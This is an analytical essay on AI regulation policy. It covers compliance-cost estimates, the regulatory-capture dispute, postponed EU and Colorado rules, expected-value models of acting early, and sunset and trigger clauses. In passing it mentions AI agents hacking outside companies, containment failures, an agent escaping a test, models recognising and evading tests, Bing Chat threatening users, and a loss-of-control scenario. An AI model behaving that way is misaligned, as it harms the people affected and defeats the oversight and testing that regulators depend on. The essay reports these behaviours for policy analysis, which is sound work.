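The French result applies to AI, but less strongly. Few AI companies have revenue near $500 million, so few will limit their growth to stay below the threshold. But a start-up approaching it might sell itself to a larger company that already has compliance staff. There are perhaps seven frontier developers, so losing a potential eighth would matter a great deal, far more than losing one competitor in a market with millions of apps. No study of the GDPR measures that risk.

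### Estimates for AI laws

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that bringing some systems into compliance with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000, and that the Act could add up to 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats the 17% figure and traces it to a single study from 2021, three years before the Act became law, so the two papers are not independent evidence for it. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a lower estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, which it attributes to the European Commission.

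The figures are compatible because the same cost takes up a larger share of a smaller budget. A cost of €40,400 is 17% of the budget for a system that takes about €240,000 to develop, but only 0.2% of the budget for a €20 million system. A software start-up with one hiring tool could therefore find the Act expensive, while a large bank could hardly notice the cost. Some companies may also spend money on avoiding the rules, which does not make anyone safer. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high compliance costs encourage firms to follow the letter of the Act while getting around as much of it as they can.

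None of these forecasts covers the Act's separate duties for frontier models, and there seems to be no official estimate of what SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 will cost developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that about five to eight companies have full duties under SB 53. If eight companies each spent $10 million a year, the total would be $80 million a year.

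A broad law can cost more in total even if each business pays very little. California's AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, would cover schools, water companies, hotels, law firms and so many other industries that AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* asks how anyone could estimate its economic effect. If such a law cost 50,000 businesses $10,000 each a year, the total would be $500 million, more than six times the figure for the eight developers.

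Automation may make compliance cheaper. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that people cannot check modern AI systems by hand fast enough, so software will have to do much of the checking. This would clearly save money on routine documents. Using software to save money on safety tests is riskier, since it might share the faults of the model it is testing.

### A frontier developer's bill

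There is no published figure for frontier developers. One cautious approach is to apply the highest European estimate, 17%, to the cost of training a frontier model. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), training programmes for the 2026 generation cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and single runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. At 17%, regulation would cost $170 million for a $1 billion run.

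Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). The $170 million cost of bringing one model into compliance would be about 0.26% of that, and the cost for three such models a year would be less than 1%. The true cost is probably lower, because Anthropic already does much of the testing that legislators would require.

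The same $170 million would be about a third of revenue for a company that only just reaches the $500 million threshold. Such a company would probably train a cheaper model and spend less on compliance, but some costs, such as that of a secure testing facility, are not much lower for a smaller company. Rules limited to frontier developers could therefore still favour the largest of them.

The comparison also leaves out delay, which could easily be the largest cost. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 20%, or $13 billion a year, a 60-day delay would cost the company about $2.1 billion in sales, more than 12 times the compliance bill. Society's loss would differ because some of those sales would go to rivals, while customers would miss benefits worth more to them than the price.

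Whether delays accumulate across releases depends on what the rule restricts. If a review takes 60 days and the developer works on its next model in the meantime, customers stay about 60 days behind where they would have been. A rule that also stops the developer from using the finished model in its research, as Amodei's waiting period would, can delay each later generation a little more. This slowdown is the rule's purpose, but it also makes customers wait longer for better models.

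Companies sometimes delay their work when no law requires it. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and Kahn reports that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. These pauses show that a developer can survive a delay of a few weeks. They are weaker evidence that it could withstand waiting for a regulator's approval, because OpenAI chose what to pause and could resume when it wanted.

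People outside the industry would also lose from a delay. Koonin expects gains in drug discovery, weather forecasting and individual teaching, and points out that productivity gains compound. A rule delays these gains more if it affects the use of AI as well as its development. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) lists regulating the most advanced systems and reducing barriers to adoption as separate tasks for the British government. A government can do both if it asks developers only for disclosure and audits, which leave hospitals and factories free to adopt existing models. Approval and pacing make this harder, since users cannot adopt a model that its developer is not allowed to release.

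### Two postponed laws

Governments have postponed broad AI laws, which is the most visible sign of trouble with them. In 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

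One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Without the others, a company would have had to guess what compliance required and perhaps redo the work later.

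In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) thinks the EU wasted the opportunity. She calls the changes more cosmetic than real, because the EU postponed the rules but left most of the excessive demands in place. A postponement can even add to costs, since companies that prepared early have spent money before their competitors, and others must plan for rules that may change again.

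Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in 2024, and it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators first delayed it to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that takes effect in January 2027. By the end of 2026, nobody had been required to comply with the original Act's duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, so there is no record of what that duty would have cost or prevented.

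Both postponements concern rules on the use of AI across many industries. The EU kept to its timetable for general-purpose models by relying on a code of practice instead of official standards, which the Commission has not requested for these models. Following the code does not give companies the legal presumption of compliance that following standards would, but writing a code for a few developers was evidently quicker than agreeing standards for everything from lifts to exam software. The delays are therefore good evidence against detailed rules for the whole economy but weak evidence against rules for frontier developers. A new licensing agency could still face similar delays if its tests were not ready on time.

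### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the companies it covers instead of the public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to letting brand-name drug makers design an approval process so expensive that no generic could enter the market.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs his council on science and technology, makes this charge against Amodei. When Amodei published his outline for legislation in November 2026, Sacks called it obvious capture, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, whereas companies that adapt many small models for business customers could not. In August he had predicted that "a DMV for AI" would create long queues and handicap the United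 States against China. (The DMV is the office where Americans wait for driving licences.)

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would instead rely on product liability to discipline AI companies. This would avoid the queues and much of the fixed cost, but liability is weakest against the catastrophes that Amodei's plan is meant to prevent.

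Amodei replied to the general charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries hard to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, for instance by exempting developers with low revenue or small training budgets. He also thinks his critics underrate the ability of fair institutions to spread power. In a post archived by The Code, he compares such institutions to courts, which can feel stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice.

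The exemptions answer much of the objection about fixed costs, if they last. In October, Sacks attacked the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress because it defined frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He is right about a threshold based only on computing power, since the price of computing keeps falling. But Anthropic's June proposal to Congress covered only companies that also had high revenue or research spending, and a bill that kept this test and adjusted it over time would leave most start-ups alone. On this point, Sacks and Amodei disagree more about how to draft the law than about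 its principle.

Open-weight developers have more reason to object to an approval rule than companies that sell access to their models. Those companies can withdraw a model if the government objects and can charge customers for the cost of compliance, while a developer that gives its model away can do neither. American rules would also not stop Chinese companies from releasing open-weight models, and could leave American users with fewer domestic alternatives.

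In July 2026, dozens of technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, wrote to the US government to oppose restrictions on open-weight models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Anthropic's CEO denied ever advocating a ban and said he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models and address their particular risks. It is hard to see how a strong approval law could do both without stopping some open releases. Stopping them would also help companies that sell access to their models, including Anthropic, whatever Anthropic's motives. Exempting open releases from the law would remove that advantage but leave dangerous capabilities available to anyone.

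Both men have financial interests in the outcome. Amodei runs one of the companies that would gain from weaker competition. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, points to Sacks's extensive investments in AI in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). It is more useful to ask whose costs a rule would raise, since neither man's interest settles whether the rule is good. A requirement that binds only the five to eight largest developers raises only their costs, while one that binds every developer or blocks free models may raise their rivals' costs more.

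Capture can also make rules too weak. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, especially under the guidance of the company winning the race. The history of the state laws gives this worry some support. CSIS finds that the most forceful bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A requirement for outside evaluation was dropped from New York's RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and legislators added one to SB 53 but later removed it.

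### Can safety rules increase adoption?

Regulation can also have an economic benefit if customers are more willing to buy a product that someone has checked. Kahn points out that people broadly support licensing drivers and inspecting vehicles, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He concedes that larger chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but says there is still plenty of competition. CSIS similarly argues that a federal framework could increase trust in American AI abroad.

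A small benefit could cover the cost of compliance. In the example above, a 0.26% rise in Anthropic's sales would bring in as much as the $170 million bill, though the company would keep only part of that as profit. The same rise would not cover the cost of a 60-day delay.

There is little direct evidence that AI safety rules have this effect. Amodei writes that rivals copy Anthropic's responsible practices once recruits say those practices are why they chose Anthropic, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers. He is describing his own company, and the practices were voluntary. He also blames the public's negative view of AI on a "crisis of trust", but thinks the industry will win people back by delivering benefits such as cures for cancer.

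In the clearest case, government action reduced trust. After the temporary export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, the British government began to assess what losing access to American models would cost its economy, and the episode intensified the debate over whether Britain needs its own. Customers who fear that officials may cut them off without warning have a reason to buy elsewhere, even if they don't doubt the model's safety. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal might reassure them, but it would also give officials a permanent power to cut off access.

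## Whether to act early or wait

A permanent power to cut off access to AI models would be hard to take back, which is a good reason to hesitate before creating it. But some AI harms would be permanent too. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, or compensate people who have died. People who want to wait tend to focus on the risk of lasting bad laws rather than the lasting harms that worry people who want to act now. Both groups can point to real examples, so it makes more sense to compare a particular rule with a particular danger and ask which mistake would be harder to undo.

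Some rules are much easier to reverse than others. If a legislature repealed a disclosure law, developers could stop publishing reports and little else would change. A licensing system is harder to undo. Its agency has staff, companies that hold licences may want to keep newcomers out, and repeal would not bring back the start-ups that the system had discouraged. Harms also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A company can restore damaged files from a backup, but it can't make a stolen model secret again.

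### A simple model

Let p be the chance that a danger is real and L the loss it would cause. Early action would avoid a share e of that loss, and late action a smaller share l. On average, acting early instead of late gains:

gain = p(e − l)L

Acting early also costs something. The government and companies pay c at the start. If the danger turns out not to be real, the rule has a further lasting cost K, unless the legislature repeals it. The chance of repeal is r:

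cost = c + (1 − p)(1 − r)K

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage, and early action would avoid 30% more of the total loss than late action would. The expected gain from acting early is then $6 billion. The rule costs $1 billion to set up, and another $10 billion if it is unneeded and stays in force. If the legislature has only a 20% chance of repealing an unneeded rule, the expected cost is $8.84 billion and the government should wait. If the chance of repeal is 80%, the expected cost is $2.96 billion and the government should act early.

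The table shows the average net benefit of acting early, in billions of dollars.

| Chance that the danger is real | 20% chance of repeal | 80% chance of repeal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −5.9 | about 0 |
| 2% | −2.8 | +3.0 |
| 5% | +6.4 | +12.1 |

With these figures, a rule that is hard to repeal is worth having only if the danger has at least a 2.9% chance of being real, compared with 1% for a rule that is easy to repeal. Two people with the same estimate of the danger can therefore disagree about a law because only one of them trusts legislatures to correct their mistakes.

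The difference between e and l matters just as much. If early action avoided only 10% more of the loss, the gain would be $2 billion and waiting would be better at either chance of repeal. This is probably true of email filters, because defenders can improve them after the first attacks. Acting early helps more with encryption, because a new standard cannot protect data that someone has already copied.

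### What the model leaves out

An early rule may be aimed at the wrong thing. If there were an even chance that it missed the real danger, the gain would fall from $6 billion to $3 billion, about the same as the cost of the easily repealed rule. Waiting also gives legislators time to design a better rule, and the model does not count this benefit. It also leaves out the lasting losses from a rule that turns out to be needed, such as delayed medical advances.

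On the other hand, the model gives a dollar lost in a catastrophe the same weight as any other dollar. Most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin, and human extinction has no obvious price. The model also covers only one decision about one rule, whereas a first law can make later laws more or less likely.

The hardest number to estimate is p. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that analysts of a new drug already know what liver damage looks like and only need to estimate how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, nobody can list everything that might go wrong, let alone give each possibility a probability. Analysts who rely on past experience will leave out whatever has not happened yet.

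Carpenter and his co-authors propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost, repeating the process as both groups learn. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one government exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over a specific part of Atlanta. Working through the details can reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because a vague disaster sometimes looks much less likely once someone spells out each step. But the scenarios will still miss some catastrophes. This favours rules that help with many dangers, such as incident reporting, over rules that help only if legislators correctly predicted the danger.

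### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

Economists have built fuller models in which people learn about a danger over time. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

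In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, half of the industries using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. The estimated chance that the technology is dangerous falls from 20% to about 13% after ten years without a disaster, and to about 8% after 20.

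The best policy is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster progress justifies slower adoption because the possible damage grows with the technology. The future benefits are also so large that a short delay loses only a small part of them.

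Companies left alone would adopt the technology too quickly, since they would bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that vary by industry, or a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous industries until people are more confident that it is safe. They also note that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse, which is roughly what supporters of narrow measures hope to achieve.

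Acemoglu and Lensman model the use of AI across the economy, so their result has little bearing on when a frontier developer may train or release a system. An AI agent that escapes from a test can also harm industries that never adopted it. Their result also depends heavily on how people learn about harms. They assume that society learns at the same speed whether it uses the technology widely or hardly at all. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that if people discover harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption is generally better because they find the harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger when users can go back to what they did before.

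Both kinds of learning happen with AI. Millions of customers discover faults that no tester thought of, and researchers can study an existing model while nobody builds a stronger one. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two in a model where a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. The regulator's best policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the company may scale up in each period based on what the regulator has learned so far.

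Koh and Sanguanmoo call this policy "best" because it gives society the highest guaranteed benefit, whatever the company privately learns and however much its interests differ from the public's within the range they consider. A company that goes more slowly than the limit does no harm, because it has chosen to keep its options open. In a version of the model with a finite number of technology levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. This matters because governments cannot easily bind their successors.

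A speed limit is closer to the pacing proposals than to a fixed ban. To enforce one, officials would have to measure how far a company had scaled up, and counting its chips is much easier than measuring its model's abilities. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) arrive at a policy closer to approval before release. Their regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs controlled testing, then uses the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. A tax on harm works less well in their model because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each one believes.

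These papers show that uncertainty alone doesn't favour waiting to regulate, because a cautious regulator may want to slow the technology while people learn about it. None of them shows that a particular AI law is right.

### How much to spend

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, a person should be willing to pay about $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of dying, which is more than annual US output per person.

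Jones assumes that AI brings a 1% chance of human extinction after ten years if nobody spends anything on prevention. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year of national output would remove a quarter of it. If only people alive today count, the best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. With a modest concern for future generations, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of output a year.

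Because nobody knows the right numbers, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and wide ranges for the other assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations, but zero in a third, either because the risk was very small or because spending hardly reduced it.

One per cent of US output is roughly $290 billion a year, more than 3,000 times the $80 million that eight developers might spend complying with a disclosure law. So on Jones's assumptions the cost of such a law is trivial. But the law is worth its cost only if it lowers the risk, and Jones has no data on how well any real measure works.

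Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, looks at when a developer should do safety work. Gan's example starts with AI that can do a programmer's job and ends 18 months later with AI that outperforms the top experts. The developer uses half of its computing power for improving capabilities, 5% for safety research and the rest for serving customers. Gan borrows the AI Futures Project's assumption that humans would have a 75% chance of losing control of AI in this scenario.

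Gan then lets safety research take computing power from customers, who lose about two months' worth of service in total. If the developer raises the safety share to a constant 15%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 58%. If it instead starts with more than a third and returns to 5% halfway through, the chance falls to 51%, customers lose the same amount of service, and no new capability is delayed. Early safety research is more valuable because its results protect people for longer. If the starting risk is 25%, the early approach reduces it to 14%.

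Gan also tests what happens if a regulator must fix a constant share before knowing how safety research works. In 10 of the 13 possibilities, committing early raises the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.3 percentage points compared with an informed choice. In the other three, safety research also speeds up capabilities, and committing early can raise the chance of catastrophe by about six percentage points with the same sacrifice by customers.

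These results are calculated from assumed risks and do not estimate the real ones. Gan sets the value of safety research to match a guess that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, so the benefit would be smaller if safety research works less well than that. Gan also assumes that the regulator can see how a company uses its chips and can make it obey. Still, the advantage of early safety work does not depend on the starting risk being as high as 75%.

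### How much evidence a law needs

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They proposed four steps: classify the ways AI could cause harm, measure the marginal risk of each, list the possible policies, and work out in advance which policies would suit which conditions. Governor Newsom used similar language when he vetoed SB 1047 that year.

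In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that waiting for evidence can prevent governments from getting it. Developers choose what to reveal, and Microsoft never published a report explaining what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some harms are harder to study than others, and technology companies fund much of the research. A record without disasters can also mislead people, as it misled engineers who had seen the space shuttle Challenger fly successfully nine times before it exploded.

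Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules about what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing a certain model, from process rules about how they do it, such as a duty to register the model or report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 goals for such rules, including risk assessments, whistleblower protection and records of computing power. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 and the United States only one.

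They also answer the worry that process rules will lead to heavier ones. They argue that reports do not force anyone to pass another law, and that if the information in them persuades legislators to pass one, that is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

This reply is convincing for light reporting duties. In the simple model, such duties impose little lasting burden and are fairly easy to repeal, so even a small chance of danger justifies them. The reply is less convincing for outside assessments, which are on the list of 15 but can be expensive for a small developer. Process rules can also fail to produce evidence, as California's did after the breach of Hugging Face.

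Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s and object that five of Bommasani's co-authors did not disclose ties to companies. Those ties are a good reason to read the proposal carefully. But the tobacco comparison shows only that people can misuse a demand for evidence. By the 1960s doctors had strong statistics linking smoking to cancer, and nobody has comparable statistics on loss of control.

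The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Bommasani's group asked for strong evidence only before highly committal policies. It also called for incident reporting, though it gave regulators no specific role. Fei-Fei Li, one of its members, later helped lead the expert group that advised California to adopt disclosure and whistleblower protection. The two sides still disagree about bans and licences. Under the simple model, the standard of evidence for those should depend on how costly and permanent the rule would be and how much protection the public would lose by waiting.

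### Whether a weak law leads to a strong one

People who want strong regulation often support weak laws as a first step. Michael Dickens, who ranked light measures by their effect on extinction risk, looked for evidence that weak laws lead to stronger ones. The nearest research he found was on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. A 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, including some in the opposite direction.

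Even a reliable effect in individuals might not carry over to legislatures, where members change and opponents organise. Dickens also describes the opposite possibility, regulation fatigue, in which politicians decide that the existing law is enough. He found historical examples of each, but could not tell whether a weak law had caused a later strong one or public opinion had caused both laws.

American AI laws since 2024 provide a small test.

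| Date | What happened | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoed SB 1047 | A strong first law failed |
| September 2025 | California enacted SB 53 | A light first law passed |
| December 2025 | New York enacted a version of the RAISE Act close to SB 53 | About the same |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaced its broad AI Act before it took effect | Weaker |
| July 2026 | Illinois used nearly the same definitions and added audits | Stronger |
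| November 2026 | A California agency recommended safety standards and shutdown powers | Much stronger, but not law |
| December 2026 | Members of Congress published the MONITOR and SAFE proposals | Much stronger, but not law |

The frontier laws have mostly become stronger. The earlier laws probably helped in Illinois, where legislators could use definitions that two other states had already negotiated and argue only about the audits. SB 53 also gave California an office that receives reports and a statute that legislators can amend, which is quicker than writing a new one.

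Events explain much of the rest. In his order for stronger recommendations, Newsom cited AI agents that had hacked other companies. Members of Congress wrote their strong proposals after the Mythos announcement and the summer's containment failures, with no federal frontier law to build on. This suggests that legislators would have wanted stronger rules in late 2026 even if SB 53 had never passed, though they might have had less to copy.

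A first law can also be scaled back, as Colorado's was. That act was broad and would have affected many ordinary businesses, which had good reason to lobby against it before the deadline. Frontier laws, by contrast, bind only a few companies, some of which support them. The states have shown little sign of regulation fatigue so far, but 15 months is a short time to look for it.

### Would governments have regulated anyway?

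In late 2023, shortly after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Matthew Barnett argued that people worried about AI catastrophe were wrong to assume that governments would ignore the risk. He expected regulation to become broader and stricter as AI grew more powerful and the public more afraid. He therefore thought activists should worry less about whether governments would regulate and more about whether the rules would be good.

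Barnett's example of a badly designed rule was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The act banned breaking the digital locks on films and music, even by people who were not infringing copyright, and some critics believe it discouraged useful security research. He preferred rules that start modestly and become stricter as evidence accumulates.

Events over the next two years went against this prediction. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the federal government spent much of that year trying to stop states from regulating. Officials changed course after the Mythos model made the danger easier to see, as Barnett's theory would predict. By early December 2026, three states had frontier laws and Congress had several strong proposals, but no federal licensing or safety-testing statute was in force.

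Barnett was right that governments would respond to more capable AI, but the response has been slower and less steady than he suggested. He also gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. That could still happen. SB 53 requires developers to report some deceptive behaviour, but this falls well short of the tests he described.

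The record cannot show what governments would have done "by default", because campaigners helped bring about the policies Barnett cited, as people objected at the time, and campaigners and AI companies have worked on almost every frontier bill since. If he is right, late action is more likely than pessimists think, and there is less to gain from acting early. But a government that acts in a hurry after a frightening event may write the kind of rule he feared. This is a reason to draft the rule and hire the staff beforehand, as supporters of radical optionality recommend.

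### When a first federal law replaces state laws

Preemption is the clearest way a weak law could prevent a strong one. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. For example, a California rule might remove 20% of some risk and a weaker federal rule 10%. Developers in California would still have to meet the stricter standard if the federal rule were a floor, but if it were a ceiling, the reduction in risk there would fall from 20% to 10%.

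Supporters of a ceiling want companies to face one set of rules instead of 50. That is a reasonable aim for laws on hiring, insurance and other ordinary uses, where states differ widely, but it matters less for the three frontier laws, which are already very similar. A ceiling also stops states from responding to new evidence. In the simple model, this reduces what late action can achieve, because only Congress could then act.

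After the Senate rejected a ban on state AI regulation in 2025, President Trump signed an order that December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since then and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

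EPIC's position has a sound basis in the Constitution. Federal law overrides state law, but a president cannot make federal law alone, and an agency can override a state only with authority from Congress. The administration can still sue states or threaten their federal funding, and a state might weaken its law to avoid a dispute it would probably win.

In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, frontier developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Although Trahan is a Democrat, House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

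The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would leave stronger state laws in place, as would MONITOR and SAFE. OpenAI's June proposal would instead preempt state laws with a federal copy of them. Congress could therefore use the same state laws as a model for stricter ones or as a national limit.

The November elections may change the votes in Congress but probably not the basic disagreement. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. A federal standard that set a floor would let the state laws survive alongside it. A ceiling is easier to defend if it is at least as strong as the state rules it replaces, the condition Anthropic set in its June proposal.

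### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This makes an unneeded rule easier to remove, because its opponents don't have to win a repeal vote. In the simple model, if a sunset clause raised the chance of removal from 20% to 80%, the $6 billion gain would exceed the $2.96 billion cost.

But a legislature can also let a needed rule expire before the danger arrives, and then the gain from acting early disappears. With the same figures, a rule with a sunset clause is worth adopting as long as the chance of this mistake is below about 50%. The clause can lower that chance by requiring an independent review a year before the deadline, so that legislators know what they would lose if the rule expired.

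Experience with American sunset clauses is mixed. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 as a three-year programme and has extended it at least four times. In 2006 it made permanent most of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act that had been due to expire. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about attacks. It lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025 during a government shutdown, although nobody had decided that it was useless. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have extended the act until 2035.

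Their three-year limit on preemption was itself a sunset clause that would have returned powers to the states if Congress did nothing. That is better than permanent preemption, but if Amodei is right that extremely powerful AI is only a year or two away, the preemption could have lasted through the period when state action mattered most. An expiry date should match the speed of the technology, and three years is long enough for several generations of frontier models.

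### Laws with a trigger

With a trigger clause, like the if-then commitments that Winter and Bullock propose, the legislature passes a rule now, but the rule takes effect only after a stated event.

Suppose the trigger would activate the rule in time in 90% of the cases where the danger is real, and by mistake in 10% of the cases where it is not. The gain in the simple model falls from $6 billion to $5.4 billion. The cost falls from $8.84 billion to about $1.8 billion, even if the legislature has only a 20% chance of repealing an unneeded rule. If the trigger works in time in only 30% of real cases, the gain is also about $1.8 billion and no longer exceeds the cost.

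The main difficulty is therefore choosing the triggering event. "An AI model helps to cause an epidemic" is clear but far too late. "A model becomes dangerous" is early enough, but lawyers could argue for years about whether it has happened. A better trigger would be something investigators can observe that usually comes before a catastrophe, such as an AI agent breaking into an outside company's network without instructions. A test result is a weaker trigger, since developers can avoid the test and models may recognise that they are being tested.

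Carpenter and colleagues raise a related problem with a proposal to shut down any model that could help make a biological weapon. Officials need some idea of what such help would look like to write the rule, and the first real case may be different. Giving the rule several alternative triggers for a shutdown would reduce this problem, as would letting an agency add new ones after a public hearing.

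Legislators can also change their minds when the trigger is about to bring a rule into force, as the EU did when it postponed some of the starting dates in its AI Act. An event is harder to postpone than a date, but a legislature can still amend the law after the event and before the rule takes effect.

A trigger also works only if someone notices the event and reports it. The breach of Hugging Face would have been a reasonable trigger for mandatory outside testing, but if Hugging Face hadn't noticed it, the testing rule might never have taken effect.
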